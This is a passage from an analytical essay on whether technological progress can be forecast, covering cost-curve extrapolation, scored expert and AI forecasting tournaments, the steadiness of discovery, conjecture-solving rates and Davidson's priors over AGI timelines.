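The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because shocks are not independent. A year in which a cost fell unusually fast tended to be followed by another, and runs of good or bad years cancel out less than isolated ones. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the actual ones at almost every horizon up to 20 years, and the predicted distribution of errors also agreed well with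 the actual distribution.

Persistent shocks make a considerable difference to the company in the example. The table applies both versions of the formula to its forecast.

| Years ahead | Median cost, as share of today's | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, persistent shocks | Chance of no fall, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 28% to 133% | 22% to 169% | 16% |
| 10 | 37% | 11% to 124% | 7% to 188% | 11% |
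| 20 | 14% | 2% to 99% | 1% to 199% | 7% |

At ten years, the chance of no fall is 11% instead of 5%. The range widens at longer horizons, but a fall becomes more likely because the drift has more time to outweigh the shocks. The company can be more confident about the direction of change over 20 years than over five, but much less confident about its size.

The theory matches the data well, but the 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because forecasts made a year apart for the same product share most of their data. To account for this, the researchers simulated many artificial sets of technologies with the same overlaps and checked that the real errors looked like the simulated ones. They also chose θ to match the errors they were explaining. When they estimated it from the individual technologies, the average was only about 0.25, which the tests rejected. Still, adjusting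 one number could not have produced a fit at so many horizons unless the errors had grown as the theory predicts.

Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by roughly the amount expected if the drift stays constant. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond 11 years there are signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this well.

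Farmer and Lafond offer the method as a benchmark for others to beat, and others have beaten it for some technologies. Tsai and colleagues describe a study in which equations that biologists use to model interacting species forecast the performance of passenger aircraft more accurately than Moore's law did.

### The solar forecast ten years on

Readers of a hindcast can always suspect that its designer knew the outcome. Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast, for the price of solar modules up to 2030. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the same values as in the example above. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

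For 2023, their formula gives a median of $0.30 per watt and a 95% range from $0.07 to $1.26. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in the 2013 dollars of the forecast. The cost fell by about 12% a year instead of 10% and ended well inside the range.

The top of the range was 17 times the bottom, so an outcome within it is weak evidence that the margin was right. The median's accuracy is more impressive, because many other published figures were much further off. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections from nine teams that model the world's energy and climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010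 and 2020, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which over ten years leaves 20% of the original cost, compared with 77% at the average projected rate.

The modellers called their figures projections rather than forecasts, but policymakers relied on them. Many of the models also set a minimum for solar costs, and actual costs have since fallen below several of those minimums. A forecast from 2010 that simply applied Wright's law came much closer to the cost in 2020.

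The gap has since narrowed. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts for 2040 with about 570 more recent scenarios. For solar, 85% of the scenarios were still above their median forecast, but most of the difference disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs.

The method can also estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another, which investors often want to know. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and, like coal, has no long-term trend in price. The difference between the logarithms of the two costs is ln 3, or 1.10, and it shrinks by 0.10 a year. The chance that solar is cheaper therefore reaches 50% after 11 years, in 2024. More volatility in the rival's price makes the forecast less certain before and after that date but does not change the date. Solar modules had fallen below a third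 of their 2013 price by 2023.

### The technologies left out

Before testing their method, Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the evidence that these were improving was too weak. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They explain that they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they selected them using each technology's complete record, including the years they were about to forecast. A forecaster in the past could not have done that, so in this respect the trials were not true hindcasts.

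The exclusion matters little if the missing products had flat prices, because the error formula does not depend on the drift and works equally well when the drift is zero. It is more serious if it removed products whose costs fell for some years and then rose again, since these would have produced some of the largest errors. Farmer and Lafond report that their results barely changed when they discarded half of the 53 remaining technologies at random. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the result, but it can't show how the original, selective exclusion affected it.

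The method needs a price history, which neither nuclear nor solar power had at the end of the 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958, so a government could not have used the method then to choose between them. Since then, the price of solar modules has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of American nuclear electricity has fluctuated but roughly doubled or tripled. With a few decades of data, the method would have been useful, because the drift it estimates can be positive as well as negative. Extrapolating from the actual costs of nuclear plants would have shown further increases, while experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs stayed too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

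Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The cost of carbon capture has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. Coal, oil and gas prices are similar to those of 140 years ago, because companies have become much better at finding and extracting fuel but have also had to turn to deposits that are harder to reach. Only a small group of technologies, including solar power, wind power, batteries and transistors, has become steadily cheaper for decades. The method therefore applies to technologies whose past costs already show which group they belong to. The evidence does not support using it for a new invention on the assumption that inventions generally get cheaper.

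The data are also biased before anyone chooses among them. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find with at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, which excludes any product that failed after six years. Many of the series come from studies of cost declines, and researchers on that subject had little reason to write about products that stayed expensive. A large share of the chemicals come from a 1972 book by one consulting firm. Lafond and colleagues concede that their data probably have "a strong sample bias", and they suspect the same of the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. Their own estimates include a fall of 44% per doubling for transistors and 5% for wind turbines.

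Better data would be the best answer to this criticism. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the Oxford group's work on such curves and ends with an agenda for further research. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer*, a new programme will collect data on the energy transition and on the spread and performance of AI, and publish them through Our World in Data. Records that begin before anyone knows whether a technology will succeed would avoid much of the bias, provided that researchers also keep the data on technologies that fail.

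### When the trend changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend. For example, the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for most of the twentieth century, then began to rise in about 1980. A forecaster using a random walk with constant drift in 1979 would have had no warning of this change from the model.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several clear breaks, which they did not remove or model, so the measured forecast errors already include the effect of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not frequent or large enough to make forecasting useless. This is a good answer for the kinds of break in the records, over horizons of up to 20 years, but it does not cover kinds of disruption that none of the 53 technologies went through.

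Forecasters can sometimes predict a change in a cost trend by looking at the parts of the cost separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind and solar power with about 20,000 data points from dozens of countries. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as foundations, installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a larger share of the total, so the total falls more slowly. If both trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will never go below about $35. For solar farms, module costs and the remaining costs have both been falling by about 12% a year, which would bring solar electricity down to about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

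Extending the line for wind's total cost would miss this slowdown, although the data already contain evidence of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that it occurred because engineers have made wind power cheaper largely by building bigger turbines, which are harder to install, while solar panels have stayed about the same size. Popper wanted people who rely on trends to explain the conditions behind them in this way. The result also revises the view of Way and colleagues, Farmer among them, who wrote in 2022 that they knew of no empirical evidence for floors under the cost of clean energy.

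Forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law will eventually diverge as growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Under Moore's law the cost of solar electricity would keep falling at the same rate, while under Wright's law the decline would slow too, and the median for 2050 would be $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour instead of $8. The hindcasts don't show which law is right, because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of them. Forecasters will therefore be relying on both laws in conditions where neither has been properly tested, though the gap between the two is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

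### What a cost leaves out

Researchers in this field mostly forecast unit cost, because they have data on it and can compare it across technologies. Unit cost is an imperfect measure even of technical progress, because it leaves out changes in quality. The data include television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper, and Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip is very different from an early one. A falling price therefore usually understates the improvement. These changes in quality also add noise to the data, and Farmer and Lafond expect cleaner data to make forecasts more accurate.

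Cost is an even less reliable guide to what happens in society. Modules now account for less than half the cost of a solar farm. In 2023, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, they cost $260 per kilowatt, while the rest of the system cost between $300 and $900. The cost of electricity from the same equipment also varies widely between countries. About half of that variation comes from how much electricity a panel yields, which depends mainly on sunshine, and about a quarter comes from the cost of borrowing. A government can lower borrowing costs by making loans safer, and a rise in interest rates can offset the savings from years of technical progress. These figures exclude the batteries and power lines a country needs once it gets much of its electricity from solar power.

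Way and colleagues apply probabilistic cost forecasts to scenarios for the whole energy system. They find that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the climate damage it would avoid. But the researchers set how quickly countries build the new system in each scenario, so the forecasts give the likely cost of that choice and don't predict whether countries will make it.

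Farmer and Lafond had no tested margin of error when they extrapolated the growth of solar energy production, and they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its trend. Their simple extrapolation implied that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That was far too high, since solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people use. They contrasted the extrapolation with a scenario from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. That scenario now looks too low.

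Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) have since developed and tested a method for forecasting growth that levels off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they fitted S-curves to the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and report that their point forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. Mature technologies are by definition ones that succeeded, so the method has the same bias towards survivors. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000. At the bottom of that range, solar would be one large source of energy among several, while at the top, the world would be using several times as much energy as it does now.

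## The view that skilled judgement gives usable forecasts

People can take into account things that an S-curve fitted to the growth of solar power leaves out, such as next year's election or a planned tariff on imported panels. They can also make forecasts where there is no curve to extend. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) quotes a forecaster who wrote in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster added that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

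A single successful forecast proves little, because anyone who looks back through enough forecasts can find one. Defenders of skilled judgement therefore collect probabilities on many questions, wait for the outcomes and score every answer, which produces the track record that a follower of Popper could ask for. Each question has to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will gene therapy transform medicine by 2035?" fails this test, while "Will US regulators approve a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease by the end of 2035?" comes much closer to passing.

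### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Researchers average these scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

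To score well, a forecaster needs calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose a regulator rules on 20 new drugs and approves ten. One forecaster gives every drug a 50% chance of approval. Another gives 80% to ten drugs, of which the regulator approves eight, and 20% to the other ten, of which it approves two. A third sorts the drugs the same way but gives them chances of 100% and 0%.

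| Forecaster | Error from poor calibration | Remaining error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an investor choose between drugs. The one who says 100% or 0% sorts the drugs as well as the one who says 80% or 20%, but gets a worse score for overconfidence. The regulator approved only 80% of the drugs that the overconfident forecaster was certain it would approve, and the squared gap between 100% and 80% is 0.04.

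The Brier score also rewards honesty. A person who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.20 by saying 100%. Saying 80% gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

The Brier score is less suitable for rare events with large consequences, which include many important inventions. When such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, a small difference given that the second thought it ten times as likely. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks. If the event happens, this score is −ln(f), where f is the forecast probability, so the first forecaster scores 4.6 and the second 2.3.

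### Experts, volunteers and simple rules

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of the questions closed within one, three or five years. The experts struggled to forecast better in their own fields than specialists from other fields, or to beat a simple rule that extrapolated from how often leaders had fallen, policies had changed or economies had shifted. Experts who explained events by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range questions in their own subject.

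Tetlock and colleagues reject the conclusion many readers drew, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They add that the book had no data on whether forecasts more than five years ahead are futile. But the result still weakens the argument for judgement that people can weigh causes a simple rule leaves out, since the experts knew about those causes and this made them little more accurate.

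A later tournament gave better results. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, held a contest between teams of researchers to find out which could best predict world events. *Research summary prediction polling* lists questions such as whether a ruler would fall, whether an armed conflict would break out or what a commodity would cost. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. By Tetlock's account, its forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

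The project called the top 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". Few were professional experts on the questions. They tended to be good with numbers, open to changing their minds and willing to revise their forecasts often in small steps. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, which luck alone could not explain. The more famous claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30% is less secure, because the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market and nobody knows how well it reflected their best judgement.

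Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But people who forecast scientific progress usually want to look decades ahead.

### Why a combined forecast beats most of its members

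Much of the project's success came from combining forecasts. The simplest method is to average them, and for Brier scores the benefit is exact:

score of the average = average of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast, 60%, has a squared error of 0.16, and the difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the average of the forecasters' squared errors, and it is smaller whenever they disagree.

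Even with this guarantee, some member of the group is usually closer than the average on any one question. But who is closest changes from question to question, and if people's mistakes are partly independent, the average is more accurate than most of them over a long series.

Adding poor forecasters can still make a group worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between human professionals and AI forecasting systems on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. The Good Judgment Project gave extra weight to its most accurate members for the same reason.

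The project also pushed its average forecasts towards 0% or 100%. As Long Now summarises Tetlock's explanation, if everyone puts the chances at about 66%, the real chances are probably higher. Three people might start from even odds and each find an independent clue that doubles the odds in favour. Each would say 67%. Someone who had all three clues would double the odds three times, to eight to one, and say 89%. But if all three people had got the same clue from the same newspaper article, 67% would be right. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore has to judge how much of the evidence the forecasters share.

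### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked some experts to forecast much further ahead, questioning 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The outcomes were known by 2022. Both groups estimated the chances that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other assigns every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

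| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

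Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance of becoming nuclear powers to the countries that later declared themselves to be, and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, whose accuracy fell with time about 2.5 times as fast as that of the nuclear forecasts.

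Tetlock and colleagues found that when specialists in nuclear weapons put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, while other forecasters were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had expected the specialists' stake in their subject to distort their forecasts, since a specialist in nuclear weapons seems more important if the weapons are about to spread. But the participants had been promised anonymity, so these experts had less to gain from an alarming forecast than experts who speak in public.

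The evidence is limited in other ways. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the result depends on the same three countries for every forecaster. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance. They describe the result as a proof of concept from easy questions in a calm period.

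Long forecasts also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%.

Most people who gave an event a 10% or higher chance of happening within five years raised that estimate too little for the longer periods, though the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Someone making the same mistake would underestimate the chance that a breakthrough with a steady hazard rate happens within a generation.

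Even a good score can't show that a forecaster judged the risk of a single rare event correctly. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out in the first ten years, and nobody can rerun the period to find out which group judged the risk correctly.

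### From politics to technology

A good record on elections and wars may not carry over to inventions. *The knowability of the future*, a study by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues, tested about a million forecasts from four platforms. Most came from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on the dollar implies a 70% chance. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies on average, but were systematically too high for technology and military conflict and too low for elections. Gilead told the newspaper Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. The good average therefore comes mostly from subjects unlike scientific discovery, and on technology the forecasters expected more to happen before the deadline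 than actually did.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert forecasts against trend models. The expert forecasts came from elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for a range of likely values, such as the cost of wind power in ten years. The researchers found six energy technologies with both past elicitations and known costs. They generated forecasts from various past years with models based on Wright's law or Moore's law, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

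The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts', and their ranges contained those costs more often. Both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Despite their worse record, the experts were more confident about 2030, generally giving narrower ranges than the models. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews had also found experts overconfident.

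Meng and colleagues think all the forecasts underestimated progress because government policies, social pressure and market forces changed the whole energy sector. This is a serious problem for the case for judgement, because experts can consider new policies that a cost curve leaves out, yet their forecasts were still less accurate than the curves.

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because researchers chose them after seeing decades of falling energy costs, while the experts had to make their forecasts in advance. The six technologies also went through the same policy changes, so they are not independent tests. Elicitations select people for their knowledge of a technology rather than a record of accurate forecasts, so the study doesn't show how superforecasters would have done.

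The experts also erred in the opposite direction from traders in prediction markets. The experts expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, while the traders expected more technological events by a given date than occurred. These findings are compatible, because a cost can fall steadily through many small improvements in products that already sell, while a single obstacle can make a launch or an approval miss its deadline. A bias measured on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to correcting forecasts of the other.

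Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about things they can judge well. A new technology has no price history to extrapolate, but engineers can say how complex its design is and how much each installation must be adapted to its site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts to rate a technology on these characteristics, then look up how quickly costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. All of these technologies succeeded, so the method still needs testing on some that failed.

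### AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on the kinds of question that tournaments usually ask. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In its *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Assuming a linear rate of improvement, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

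The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the baseline as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The copier line* notes that the baseline includes only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets, and argues that AI systems may score well on such questions by copying the market price.

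Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. On Metaculus, the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants.

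These systems make the line between judgement and extrapolation less clear. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on such judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can look up past frequencies for almost every part of a question, and one of Preseen's read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If de Neufville is right, part of what looks like intuition in good forecasters is a shortcut to the counting that trend forecasters do openly.

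AI could also shorten the wait for results, because developers can test a system on hindcasts (forecasts of past events) and score them at once. For short horizons, this works if the events happened after the model's training data ends. A 25-year test is much harder, because recent training text would include the outcomes. Developers would have to train a model only on documents from before, say, 2000, and they couldn't be sure they had excluded all later text.

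Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how much cheaper batteries will become if they double a subsidy. Popper regarded conditional predictions as the scientific kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Forecasting experts interviewed for the article in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Progress on these questions is also harder to measure, because if a government decides against doubling the subsidy, nobody finds out how that would have affected the price.

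## Whether the pace can be foreseen when the discoveries cannot

Anyone who extends a cost curve or gives odds on a breakthrough assumes that a forecaster can know something about the pace of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be. Critics who follow Popper infer that if people cannot know today what they will learn tomorrow, they cannot know how quickly they will learn it. Defenders answer that individual events can be unpredictable while their total stays steady, as with decaying atoms or the French crimes that Quetelet counted.

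Radioactive decay shows that the critics' inference does not always hold. But inventions, unlike atoms, are not interchangeable, so a steady overall pace of invention would need another cause. The main candidates are a large number of small advances, ideas that several people are ready to find at once, and a growing research effort. The trend would break for a different reason depending on which of these sustained it.

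### What could keep the total steady

Suppose a field's yearly progress is the sum of 100 independent projects, and each project's contribution typically varies by as much as its average size. The total then varies by only about 10%, because good and bad results partly cancel. With 10,000 projects it varies by 1%.

Some technologies do seem to improve this way. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 among its causes, such as cheaper silicon and larger factories. The largest cause accounted for about a quarter of the fall, and it was that panels turned more sunlight into electricity.

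The cancelling depends heavily on the projects being independent. If their results have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all use the same instrument or software, the total for 100 projects varies by 33%, and the total for 10,000 still varies by 32%. A trend built from small advances should therefore break when something affects most of the projects at once, or when one advance is as large as all the others together.

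Simultaneous discovery suggests a second reason for a steady pace. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and the planet Neptune. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has its ingredients, so the loss of any one inventor changes little. Of the 264 such cases Robert Merton later studied, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, and 11 had six or more.

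Chance could produce much of this pattern. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61, four in 15 and five in 3, which is close to Merton's counts. An average of 368 apples go untouched although all are within reach, so Merton's list does not prove that any particular discovery was inevitable.

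Still, in both accounts the pace depends on how many ideas are within reach and how many people are looking for them, and a forecaster can know something about each. On this view, a trend breaks when a new ingredient, such as a better microscope, puts many ideas within reach, or when people have found most of the ideas that the old ingredients allow.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) give evidence for growing effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They write the rate of progress as

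rate of progress = research productivity × research effort,

and measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Keeping chips on Moore's law took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. With the effort of 1971 and the productivity of 2014, the number of transistors on a chip would double about every 36 years instead of every two. For the American economy as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the extra effort only partly made up for the loss and growth slowed by a little under half.

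If this account is right, a curve's smoothness comes largely from budgets and hiring. The trend should weaken when effort stops growing, which a forecaster could predict from company accounts and university enrolments. It should speed up if researchers gain a large new source of effort.

### Twenty open problems

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas, because an open problem has a clear statement, a date when someone posed it and, usually, a date when someone solved it. Suppose each problem has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of h years. The chance that mathematicians solve it within t years is

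1 − 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of 100 years, the chance in a decade is 6.7%. For twenty independent problems, the chance that at least one falls in the decade is

1 − 2^(−20 × 10/100) = 1 − 2^(−2) = 75%.

A forecaster who has no idea which problem will be solved, or how, can therefore be fairly confident that at least one will be. Twenty problems are too few to give a steady total, though. There is a 25% chance of no solutions in the decade, a 36% chance of exactly one and a 39% chance of two or more. With 2,000 problems, the forecaster could expect 134 solutions, give or take about 11. If all twenty problems depended on the same missing idea, so that they would be solved together, the chance of any solution would drop from 75% to 6.7%, the same as for one problem.

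The half-life of 100 years is a rounded estimate from real data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used a method from medical statistics that includes unsolved problems by counting the years they have been open so far. The share still open fell roughly exponentially with age, and the best fit had a half-life of 117 years.

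Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. They settled on a solution rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. The half-life is shorter, at 69 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

| Estimate | Half-life (years) | Chance for one problem in a decade | Chance of at least one solution among twenty |
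|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 69 | 9.5% | 86% |
| Round figure | 100 | 6.7% | 75% |
| Bergal | 117 | 5.8% | 69% |

The estimates agree well enough for a rough forecast, but both depend on which problems people remember. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to list a conjecture that took a century to settle than one settled in three years. Old problems that nobody solved may also have been forgotten.

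The data also do not establish that the rate was constant. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of solutions in their list grew by about 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, and the number of conjectures by about 2%, roughly in line with world population. More mathematicians were posing and solving problems, and this growth hid whatever pattern the waiting times would have had with a fixed number of people. Several other curves fitted almost as well as the exponential, which Hisano and Sornette chose because it was the simplest.

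They also estimated a 41% chance that by 2024 someone would settle "P versus NP", the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in New Scientist, based on only 18 problems, all solved, was 50%. The 41% is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years at a constant rate of 0.01 a year. But mathematicians had already failed for 41 of those years. If the rate is constant, only the remaining 12 years count, and the chance of a solution in that time was 11%. The problem is still open.

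### Davidson's use of the method for AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long researchers had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

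Davidson started from Laplace's rule that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from the start of AI research in 1956 as one attempt gives 64 failures by 2020 and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

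He therefore replaced the rule's starting value. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then in the version he prefers the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Most of the effort goes into choosing N. Davidson compared AGI with several classes of project, including notable conjectures. The AI Impacts data imply that such a conjecture has a yearly chance of about 1/170 of being proved, and setting N to 170 would give 6.4% by 2036. He thought the conjectures had the best data of any class but were the least informative, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

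His results also depended on what he counted as an attempt. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he used growth in total researcher-years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he used growth in computing power. Both were growing fast, so a few years would contain many attempts. Combining these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

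A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson can answer part of this objection by choosing N so that the results hardly change if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. But he still has to judge how hard the project is, and he said openly that this choice was subjective. He also excluded evidence of how close researchers were to AGI, so the method gives a starting point for someone who lacks such evidence. It can't detect a rise in the chance per year unless the rise comes from an input it counts.

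### The constant rate meets 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

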